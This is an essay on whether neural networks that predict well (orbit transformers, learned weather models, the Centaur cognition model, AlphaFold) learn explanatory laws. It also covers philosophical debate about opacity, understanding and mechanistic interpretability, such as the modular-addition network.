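Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the network had encoded the force and that fine-tuning had erased it. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and looked for the force with a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal activity.

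On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in the training data, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A probe applied directly to the input positions reached only 0.45, so the network must have contributed to the first probe's accuracy. When Internò and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was 0.05. They traced part of this drop to the planet's speed and its distance from the star, which became harder to read from the network, while mass was as easy to read as before.

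They blamed the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This is a fair criticism of the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It doesn't apply to the test on 10,000 systems, where the stars had many different masses and the network failed anyway.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of an exploding star, the networks predicted poorly and a linear probe recovered almost no information about the gas's energy, with an average error of 140 per cent. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent, presumably by teaching the networks something they had not learned in their original training.

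So the test was partly at fault, but the linear probe has limits too. Symbolic regression on its estimates produced an inverse-square term plus a remainder, which only approximates Newton's law. The probe also can't show that the network uses the force to make its forecasts, because the force, like the barometer needle, might be informative without affecting the outcome. Vafa and colleagues had avoided linear probes for a similar reason. They asked whether the network would rely on Newton's law when it learned a new task, and the evidence that it would not is still fairly strong.

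### Kepler's network and Newton's network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own symbol instead of a number, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. The network had to learn from the data which symbols were close together, and Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. As a result, it could not calculate accurate distances, which it needed to calculate the force.

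Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well, because small errors build up when a network forecasts from its own forecasts. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to recover from errors. The new networks forecast well, but how closely they represented the force depended on how many past positions they were given. The table shows how accurately linear probes could read each quantity, with 1 as a perfect score.

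| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, as if it fitted Kepler's ellipse to the orbit and predicted positions along it, and with two positions it encoded the force almost perfectly.

A little algebra makes the second result less surprising. If the time step Δt is short, the next position is approximately

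2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

The two positions supply everything needed for the forecast except the acceleration, so a network that is given only those two can hardly forecast well without calculating something close to it. The task in this experiment was also easier than the one Vafa and colleagues had set, because the star always had the same mass and the acceleration therefore depended only on the planet's position.

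The network with the longer history made better long-range forecasts, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to errors than a calculation from two points. That network arguably learned one of Kepler's laws, but it represented force less well than the other network did. For these orbits, more accurate prediction is therefore not a reliable sign that a network is closer to Newton's laws.

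The difference should matter when something disturbs the orbit. If a second star passed by, the planet would leave its ellipse, and someone who knew only the ellipse could not predict its new path. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network based on forces would predict better in situations outside its training data, but they present this as speculation and did not test it.

### Building the physics in

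Other researchers had recovered Newton's law from data before Vafa and colleagues began. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of NASA data on the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network calculated an interaction between each pair of bodies, added up those on each body, and divided the total by an adjustable number to get the body's acceleration. It also treated the interactions that two bodies exert on each other as equal and opposite.

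Lemos and colleagues had, in effect, built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the model. The adjustable number served as mass and the interaction as force, so the network only had to learn how the force depends on the masses and the distance. Symbolic regression on the part of the network that learned this gave the correct inverse-square law.

The formula then predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. When the formula replaced the network's own calculation of force, the average error in the estimated masses fell from about 9 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The mass estimates were still poor for bodies that barely affect the others. Venus, for instance, has no moon, so the data contain little information about its mass.

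Lemos and colleagues say they succeeded only because of what they had built in, so their result doesn't show that accurate prediction leads to Newton's law without help. Simple cases may need less built in. In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), a network with no prescribed form of equation learned to describe motion under gravity using combinations of distance and velocity, the quantities a physicist would use.

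Physical knowledge helps most when a network uses it to produce its forecasts. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks trained to forecast a pendulum's swing from a pair of images. One repeatedly predicted the features of the next image. The other estimated the pendulum's position and speed once, then calculated its motion from a learned energy function. Over 400 steps, the typical error in the angle was about 50 degrees for the first and 13 for the second. The second was also trained on true accelerations, so the comparison is not entirely even. For planets, Christou and colleagues found that better estimates of physical quantities did not automatically improve long-range forecasts.

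*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) calls the orbit experiment the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. It concludes that explanatory structure has to be encouraged during training because it cannot simply be extracted afterwards. Work by Liu and colleagues supports the claim about training, but the claim about extraction is too strong, because Internò and colleagues extracted an approximate inverse-square law from a network that had learned only to predict positions.

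### What about language models?

These networks are tiny by 2026 standards and were trained only on coordinates or images. Their failures are weak evidence about the largest language models, whose training text includes many explanations of Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model the orbits of five simulated planets, with ten force values per orbit, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the values were forces, and could not fine-tune the models or run the full probe on them. The test shows that the models failed to recognise a familiar law in unlabelled numbers, but it does not establish that they had not learned the law.

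A fairer test would let a model do experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) places language models in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. In one, gravity weakens in proportion to distance instead of distance squared, and everything drifts steadily north. After 16 rounds of experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had found the law of gravity but missed the drift, and its explanation scored four out of ten. The data could have revealed the drift, so the error was the model's. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

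### Weather models in unfamiliar weather

Learned weather models are a more practical case, because they now compete with forecasts computed from the equations of physics. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024), Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested Pangu-Weather, which Huawei trained on decades of past weather. They changed the simulated atmosphere in ways that don't occur in the records and checked whether the model responded as physicists expect.

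Researchers tested a weather model by changing one condition at a time. When they added a constant source of heat in the tropics to an averaged atmosphere, the model produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. A patch of low pressure added over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane, but only if the pressure was at least about 4 hectopascals below its surroundings. No hurricane formed when they removed all moisture from the air. Because these experiments isolated the effect of each change, they are much better evidence of what the model learned than a good record of forecasts. They show that it had learned some real dependencies, including that hurricanes need moisture.

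Pangu-Weather failed a different test. Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) made extremely small changes to its starting conditions. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very quickly at first, which is why nobody can forecast the weather in detail months ahead. In Pangu-Weather they did not, so a scientist who relied on it would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. The model's training probably caused this error. Training a model to minimise its average error favours smoothing over small, unpredictable details, which is where the fast growth begins.

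In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of another model, FourCastNet, on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had no tropical cyclones from Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. The researchers then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

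The version of FourCastNet trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast one accurately and consistently underestimated its strength. Yet it forecast the world's weather as a whole about as well as the other version, so the usual measure of accuracy did not reveal the failure. Versions trained without the strong cyclones of only one ocean region showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there. FourCastNet had therefore learned something about strong cyclones that holds in more than one ocean, but it could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones.

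The gap in the data only partly explains this failure. A physics-based model doesn't need examples of Category 5 storms, because the equations for air and water are the same in strong storms as in weak ones. If FourCastNet had learned those equations, it wouldn't have needed the examples either. Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, but they expect other learned weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in similar ways.

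### Centaur

Human behaviour has no agreed equations, so it is harder to say what a model of it should have learned. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented one such model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They built it by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices.

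In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, added another option, or tested it on a kind of reasoning problem that was not in the training data. Simple memorisation can't account for these results.

Critics doubted that Centaur's accurate predictions showed it had captured human cognition. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) removed the instructions from some of the tasks, or replaced them with an order always to give the same answer. Centaur did best with the real instructions, but even without them it predicted the original choices better than the specialised models in several cases. This is mostly a problem with the test, in which Centaur predicts each choice from the same person's earlier ones. People are fairly consistent,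 so it can score well by continuing a pattern.

Sabrina Namazova, Sebastian Musslick and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by having Centaur take part in experiments itself, relying only on its own earlier choices. Its behaviour differed systematically from people's. Before Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained their orbit networks with noise, the networks had a similar weakness. They were accurate one step ahead but went wrong when they had to continue from their own output.

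Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed to failures in Centaur itself that no change of scoring would remove. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, while Centaur could repeat as many as 256. Centaur is a fine-tuned version of Llama, which has access to every digit in its prompt, and fine-tuning on human choices did not give it human memory limits. A theory of human memory has to explain why people forget most of a long list, but Centaur could predict choices very well without forgetting any of it.

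## Can scientists understand the world through a model they cannot read?

Scientists can learn from a model even if it is a bad theory. Centaur does not explain human memory, but psychologists could still use it to find choices that their own theories predict badly. Whether this would help them understand people depends on what understanding requires.

### Understanding and truth

Most philosophers think that to understand why something happens, a person needs an explanation and the ability to use it. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart compares two versions of this idea. In Henk de Regt's version, the explanation must fit the evidence, be consistent and come from an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible if scientists can roughly foresee its consequences without exact calculation. With the theory of gases, for example, they can foresee that pushing a piston into a cylinder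 of gas will raise the pressure, because the molecules have less far to travel between the walls and so hit them more often.

Alison Hills argues that understanding requires other abilities, such as putting the explanation in one's own words and applying it to similar cases. If Hempel's cook understands why warm water loosens a metal lid, she should be able to work out that cold water would tighten it.

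Hills also requires the explanation to be true, and de Regt doesn't. Yet people seem to understand pressure through the simplest theory of gases, which treats molecules as points with no size, and tides through Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein's has replaced. Defenders of the truth requirement can reply that the size of the molecules hardly affects the pressure of a thin gas, so the explanation doesn't depend on the false assumption. This is convincing for gases but less so for Newton, whose explanation of the tides depends entirely on the false part, the gravitational force.

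An opaque model is a problem on either account, because someone who has only its parameters and a record of good forecasts has no explanation to believe or to apply to a new case.

### Link uncertainty

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity is not what stops scientists from understanding the world through such models. She starts with a model that is easy to follow, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a chequered board. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. This continues until no coin has to move, by which time the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay in a neighbourhood where it is in the minority.

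We can learn from Schelling's model of segregation without following each coin or knowing how a programmer wrote the simulation. But the model shows only how segregation could arise from mild preferences. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. To explain why a real city is segregated, we need evidence that its residents have such preferences and act on them, and that landlords or laws aren't responsible instead. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". The geographer William Clark published some limited evidence in the early 1990s, long after Schelling devised the model.

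She then compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless, and its developers claimed that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so they can connect the network's results with existing medicine.

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained the other network on photographs from dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified which was which 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, since the theory predicts differences in faces. But the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. Sullivan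 concludes that link uncertainty prevents the network from helping us understand the origins of sexual orientation.

The comparison shows that link uncertainty matters, but it doesn't rule out that opacity matters too. If two plants get equally little water and the one in the sun grows better, both may still need more water. Similarly, we might learn more from both networks if we could read them.

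### Is opacity harmless?

Sullivan points out that climate scientists don't need to know how their computer calculates 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The answer is 5,040 whichever end it starts from. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that this is a bad comparison, because we know which function the computer is calculating but don't know this for a neural network. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels. A network that classifies handwritten digits gives an answer for every one of them, and nobody has a short rule that yields the same answers.

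They also question whether opaque models provide how-possibly explanations. One of Sullivan's examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts many diseases from medical records. Its success shows only that such predictions are possible. Unlike Schelling's model, which describes a possible cause of segregation, Deep Patient doesn't describe a possible cause of any disease.

A medical example suggests that both sides are partly right. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that the others could recover at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But a more readable model, trained on the same data, contained the rule that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. The rule matched the records because hospitals put these patients straight into intensive care, and sending them home instead could have killed them.

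Sullivan's *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022) treats this as a case of link uncertainty, since the records didn't show what would happen to the patients at home. She is right about the flaw, but researchers noticed it only because they could read the other model. They inferred that the neural network had probably learned something similar, so they decided not to use the network. Opacity makes link uncertainty harder to detect, so the two problems are less separate than she first suggested.

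Beisbart adds that reducing link uncertainty may not be enough. Scientists could have excellent evidence that a network tracks the correlations between symptoms and a disease, and still have no explanation of the disease. He contrasts learned weather models with traditional simulations. Nobody can follow all the calculations in either kind of model, but a simulation's programmers put the equations of fluid motion into it, so they know which laws it uses. A learned weather model may also contain an explanation, but forecasters can't use it until someone can describe what the model does in terms of air, heat and moisture.

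### How it learned and what it learned

Florian Boge distinguishes two dimensions of opacity. We may not know how a network learned to make its predictions, or what it found in the data that makes them accurate. He thinks the second is the special obstacle to understanding the world.

His main examples come from particle physics. In 2014, Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained networks to pick out simulated collisions that had produced a new particle. Physicists usually give such programs quantities calculated from the particle tracks, such as the mass of a particle that has already decayed. Simpler methods did much worse without these quantities, but deep networks did almost as well without them as with them, apparently because they had extracted the same information from the tracks.

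Four years later, Spencer Chang and colleagues found a way to identify such information. They reweighted simulated data so that the mass no longer helped to distinguish the new particle from the background, and checked how much accuracy the networks lost. The networks could then only guess for one hypothetical particle, but for another they still did better than chance until the researchers also removed information about the angles at which particles flew out. The researchers could therefore tell what information the networks relied on without studying how the networks had learned it.

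But they knew which quantities to remove. Boge worries about what would happen if a network found an unfamiliar pattern in real data. Astronomers already knew what a pulsar was when a network helped them discover four. But a network that flags strange collisions might leave physicists with a discovery they have no concepts to describe.

A neural network could flag particle collisions that physicists' theories don't explain. Physicists have faced a similar situation before. When they discovered the muon in the 1930s, it had no place in their theories, and Isidor Rabi later asked, "Who ordered that?" But they could measure its tracks and compare it with the electron. Physicists could also examine the collisions a network had flagged, but they might have to look at many features before finding the one that mattered.

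### The motor cortex

Boge worries about discoveries that scientists don't yet understand. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that scientists can also lose understanding they already have as they gain better predictions. Brain Inspired's *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2020), a podcast interview, introduces her view that understanding does not require truth, and that the best predictive models may therefore provide less understanding.

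One of her cases is the part of the brain that controls movement. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found that many neurons there fire fastest when a monkey moves its arm in a particular direction. The firing rate is roughly

b + k cos(θ − θ₀),

where θ is the direction of the movement, θ₀ is the neuron's preferred direction, and b and k are constants. If b is 20 and k is 15, the neuron fires 35 times a second for movements in its preferred direction, 20 times for movements at right angles to it and 5 times for movements the opposite way. To estimate where the arm is going, we can let every neuron "vote" for its preferred direction and give more weight to those that fire faster.

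Neural networks can predict arm movements more accurately from such recordings, but nothing in them is as easy to grasp as this vote. Chirimuuta thinks the simpler model provides more understanding, even though real neurons follow the cosine only approximately.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner argue that there is no fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. They accept that neural networks are hard to understand, but deny that using them hinders our understanding of the brain. A 2019 experiment on vision supports their view. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a neural network to design images for monkeys, some of which made chosen neurons fire faster than any natural image had. The researchers had used an opaque model to answer a what-if question about a real brain, which on Woodward's account is part of explaining it.

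Someone who has to choose between two models today faces Chirimuuta's trade-off. The trade-off may not last, because researchers can keep the accurate model and use it to look for a better simple one.

### When mistakes are costly

Sullivan later gave opacity a larger role. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (2022), she argues that when errors would do more harm, scientists need stronger evidence linking a model to the world and more transparency about the inferences it makes.

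Sullivan's chapter on values applies this to everyday software. A reader who wonders why a website recommended a news article may be satisfied to hear that similar users enjoyed it. She thinks someone who gets a recommendation for a doctor needs to know more to count as understanding it. They should be able to say how the recommendation would have changed if various things had been different, because a bad choice could be fatal.

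The stakes clearly affect how much we should find out before we rely on a model, but it is less clear that they affect whether we understand it. Sullivan imagines Zoe and Thijs, who use the same website to look for a flat. Zoe needs one urgently and Thijs doesn't. If they know the same things about the website, it would be odd to say that only Thijs understands its recommendations.

Sullivan has a better reason for thinking Zoe needs to know more. Zoe suspects that the website hides some flats from her because of her nationality, so "people like you chose this flat" doesn't answer her question. Similarly, a doctor can reasonably offer someone extra cancer tests because he lives in a polluted area, but a judge who refuses a prisoner parole because of his postcode owes him a different kind of reason, since the prisoner can object that he didn't commit his neighbours' crimes.

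### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2 is probably the best example of an opaque model that has changed a science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that tend to change together are likely to be close in the folded shape.

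The network combines such clues to predict where the atoms are, and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error was less than the width of a carbon atom. DeepMind, which built it, has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the protein reaches it. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal showed in the 1960s why the folding process is puzzling. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At ten trillion shapes a second, it would need more than 10²⁷ years to try them all. Many proteins fold in less than a second, so they must follow some route that avoids most of the possibilities.

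In 2022, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues tested whether programs that predict protein structures reveal anything about how proteins fold. They compared the intermediate shapes produced by eight programs, including AlphaFold 2, with experimental evidence on folding. The programs predicted folding less accurately than a trivial method based on features such as chain length.

AlphaFold may still have learned some of the physics. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave it candidate shapes without any information about related proteins, and found that its confidence scores separated accurate shapes from inaccurate ones well. They concluded that it had learned something close to an energy function, a measure of how stable each shape is. If they are right, AlphaFold resembles the network that had encoded the ellipse of an orbit better than it had encoded the force that produces the orbit.

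Biologists can use a protein's shape to explain a lot even if they don't know how the protein folded. If a drug blocks an enzyme because it fits into a pocket on the enzyme's surface, the shape of the pocket is part of the explanation, whether biologists got it from X-rays or from AlphaFold. Someone who studies folding may instead treat that shape as the fact to be explained.

The predicted shape has to be right, though. Some proteins switch between two stable shapes, and AlphaFold usually predicts only one of them. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with X-ray data and found errors even in some parts with very high confidence scores. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses.

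Many biologists already understand the world through models they cannot read. In 2024, Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna and their collaborators reported using AlphaFold to look for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. AlphaFold predicted that a little-studied protein, Tmem81, joins two others on the surface of the sperm. The researchers then disabled the gene for Tmem81 in zebrafish and mice, and the males became infertile. This showed that the protein was necessary for male fertility, without anyone needing to know why AlphaFold had suggested it.

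### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Eamon Duede argued more generally in 2023 that a neural network's opacity is harmless when the network only suggests a hypothesis that scientists can then justify independently. Philosophers have long distinguished how scientists come up with a hypothesis from how they justify it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accepted the ring because it accounted for their experiments, and they didn't need to understand how he had thought of it.

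Mathematics provides a clear example. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind worked with the knot theorists András Juhász and Marc Lackenby to train a network that predicted one property of a knot, its signature, from several geometric properties. The predictions were much better than chance and depended mainly on three of the geometric properties. Juhász and Lackenby used these three to formulate a conjecture. It was false, but they proved a corrected version. The proof does not rely on the network, so the network's opacity gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

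A model can now write the proof as well. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (2026) released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program checks the steps. If the program accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an opaque model wrote it.

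These proofs support Duede's argument and extend it by showing that the justification doesn't have to come from a person, as long as people can check it without trusting the model. But Lean checks only what someone has written in Lean, which may not be what mathematicians meant. It would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers. So mathematicians still need to read the statement of each theorem and the definitions behind it.

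*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors. Until mathematicians have checked such a manuscript, the main reason to believe it is the model's record on other problems. The model's opacity matters here because nobody knows whether the model is reliable on this particular problem.

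Even a correct proof may not help anyone understand why a theorem is true. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. As Beisbart recalls, Thomas Tymoczko objected that no human could survey the computer's work, and Paul Teller replied that people can survey it with the computer's help. Teller's reply is enough if we only want to be sure of the result, but a long list of cases still gives little idea of why the theorem is true. Mathematicians can, however, study a proof and look for a simpler one, which is one advantage it has over the parameters of a network.

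### From predictions to causes

Experiments like those on Tmem81 are the safest way to turn a prediction into a causal claim, but they are not always possible. Beisbart discusses a case from climate science, where no one can rerun the last century. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger describe a model trained on the earth's temperature and the factors that push it up or down. Researchers ran the model with and without human influences, and it reproduced the observed warming only with them. This follows John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", in which we change one factor and see whether the outcome changes.

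The method can fail if the model's inputs leave out an important cause. Suppose we trained a model on the invented weather records but gave it only the barometer needle as input. If we changed that input to "falling", the model would predict far more storms, as if the needle caused them. We could not tell from the model that the air pressure was missing.

Wolfgang Pietsch is more optimistic, because he thinks machine learning works much as Mill recommended, by comparing many cases and eliminating irrelevant factors. This should work if the data include every relevant cause, but as Beisbart says, many models receive only a few variables. Even when the method finds a cause, it doesn't show how that cause produces its effect. Climate scientists know from physics how greenhouse gases warm the earth, and they could not have learned this from Knüsel and Baumberger's model.

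A method from economics gives opaque models a more limited job. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues described it in 2018 under the name "double machine learning". Suppose that we want to know how the dose of a drug, d, affects the number of days that patients take to recover, y. Doctors give larger doses to older and sicker patients, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Let x stand for everything that affects both the dose and the recovery, and suppose that

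y = βd + g(x) + noise,

where β is the effect of each extra milligram and g can be as complicated as we like. We train one model to predict the dose from x and another to predict the recovery time from x. For each patient, we then subtract the predictions from what actually happened. Since g(x) is the same on both sides of the subtraction, it disappears, and we have

(y − predicted y) = β(d − predicted d) + noise.

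If patients who got 10 milligrams more than predicted tended to recover a day sooner than predicted, β is about −0.1 days per milligram. Researchers make the predictions for patients whose data they did not use to train the models, so the predictions can't come from memorised answers.

Neither model has to be readable, because the method uses only their predictions. But if doctors also gave larger doses to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded this, the answer will be wrong however accurate the models are. The causal claim assumes that x leaves out nothing important, and that assumption has to come from people who know how doctors choose doses.

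Where experiments are possible, a predictive model can help scientists decide which ones to do. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*, and used it to search a library of about 6,000 other compounds. The network gave a high score to a compound that chemists had developed as a possible treatment for diabetes. The researchers named it halicin, and found that it killed several dangerous bacteria in the laboratory and cleared infections in mice. Further experiments suggested that halicin disrupts the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, and bacteria need this difference to produce energy.

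## Can the model itself be explained?

The researchers who found halicin could partly explain how it kills bacteria, but not why their network had scored it highly. Anyone with the network's parameters could deduce the score from a description of the molecule, as Hempel required of an explanation, and still have little idea why halicin scored so well.

In 2021 the philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher defended deductions like this as genuine explanations. Páez quotes their argument at length in *Axe the X in XAI* to reject it. Their "indefeasibility thesis" is that an explanation remains an explanation when it becomes more complex. Suppose a law and some conditions entail an event. If we replace the law with a hundred smaller laws that together entail it, the argument is harder to understand, but the premises still entail the event. In the same way, they say, a list of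 every parameter in an image classifier, together with the numbers that encode a picture, explains why the classifier labelled the picture as it did. They make similar claims for statistical, causal and mechanistic explanations.

The thesis is right about Hempel's model, since none of his conditions limits the length of an explanation. Páez replies that the thesis is either trivial, if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone can describe it, or false, if the thesis means that people can always give a true description.

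One of his arguments for this is that nobody can verify a network's parameters, because many different settings would predict equally well. That is a real problem for a customer who sees only the outputs, but the developer has the parameters in a file. His better argument is that a trained network is a collection of particular facts, which Hempel did not count as a law. But the statement "for every input x, this network's output is f(x, θ)" also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Kepler's laws were also about particular objects, the planets of one star, and most people still call them laws.

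Páez is most convincing about how the inputs relate to the output. In a linear model, we can state the effect of each input separately. In a neural network, the effect of changing one input depends on the others, so we can't tell from the list of parameters which parts of the picture mattered. The deduction has the same fault as the one about the hexed salt, because it includes many facts that made no difference. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) concedes a technical version of this point. By its definition, any part of a network is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful".

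Páez also denies that a network is a mechanism or a causal process in Salmon's sense, since only a number passes from one artificial neuron to the next. The electronics are causal, but the same calculation can run on many different chips. He admits that an account like Woodward's would suit networks better. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt such an account in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They treat a computation as a set of variables, each of which depends on others, and ask what happens if someone sets one to a new value. An engineer can set these values in a running network, so it doesn't matter much that no physical mark or conserved quantity passes between the neurons.

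### Predicting the predictor

One way to avoid reading the parameters is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs. An engineer runs the network f on many inputs x and looks for a readable model M, such as a short list of rules, whose output M(x) is close to f(x).

Suppose that half of a bank's applicants live in the north of a city and half in the south, and that its network refuses everyone from the north and accepts everyone from the south. In the north, 90 per cent of applicants earn less than £25,000 a year, compared with 10 per cent in the south. The rule "refuse anyone who earns less than £25,000" then agrees with the network on 90 per cent of applicants. A northerner who believes the rule may ask her employer for a raise, but the network would still refuse her. The rule predicts most of the network's decisions without explaining them, just as a barometer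 predicts storms without explaining them.

The engineer could find this mistake by changing the address on an application but not the income. Some popular methods similarly make many small changes to one input and fit a simple model to the results. Páez points out that these methods can give different answers when someone repeats the sampling.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of this kind must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly accurate one would make the original model unnecessary. This is slightly too strong, since a network with a million parameters might compute something that fits on one line, and the bank could then replace the network with a correct surrogate. But even a perfect match wouldn't show how the network gets its answers. For example, two calculators can give the same answer to every multiplication problem even if one multiplies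 and the other looks up the answers in a table.

### Changing the network from inside

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers look for features, which are properties that the network encodes in its activations (the numbers its neurons produce for a given input), and for circuits, which are the parts of the network that carry out a particular task. Reading one neuron at a time rarely works, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

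Researchers can simply observe the activations, but they learn more by changing them. In a standard test, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". To find out which components produce this answer, researchers use a method called activation patching:

- They run the sentence and store all the activations.
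- They run a second version in which Juana gives the mango away, so that the right answer is "Kristi".
- They run the second version again, but replace the activations of one component with those stored from the first.

If the model now answers "Juana", that component carries enough information to determine the answer. Researchers can also put activations from the second version into the first to test whether the model needs the component to answer correctly.

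This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and a cleaner one than nailing down a barometer needle, because the engineer sets the activations directly and can repeat the experiment exactly. Negative results still need care, because if removing a component changes nothing, the component may be irrelevant or another may have compensated for its loss.

### Adding on a clock

The best-known success of this approach is a small network that Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues described in 2023. They trained it to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing the total by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. During training, the network first memorised the sums it was shown. Much later, it quite suddenly began to get new sums right.

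The researchers worked out how it did this. The network places a on a circle by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and it does the same with b. It then multiplies these values and combines the products according to a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and a similar rule for the sine. This gives the position of a + b on the circle. Finally, each possible answer c gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

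One circle isn't enough to make the correct answer stand out. If k is 41, an answer that is too large by 11 scores 0.998, because 11 × 41 is 451, just one short of the 452 that makes four complete turns of the circle. The network therefore used five values of k and added up the scores. A wrong answer may do well on one circle, but only the right one gets the top score on all five.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, removing part of the network's activity to see what changed. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions worse, while removing all the others did no harm. They also found that the trigonometric part had been growing steadily before the network suddenly improved, which happened when the network lost the answers it had memorised.

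This is a mechanistic explanation because it breaks the task into steps, locates them in the network, and correctly predicts the results of interventions. It would have been much harder to find if mathematicians had not already known the trigonometry. It also doesn't apply to every network trained on the task. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks average the two positions on the circle instead of multiplying. Both kinds get the sums right, so their answers alone don't show which method they use.

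### Does a network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite the addition network among the evidence that networks can contain explanations. They use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of a model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They see extracting this account as the aim of interpretability.

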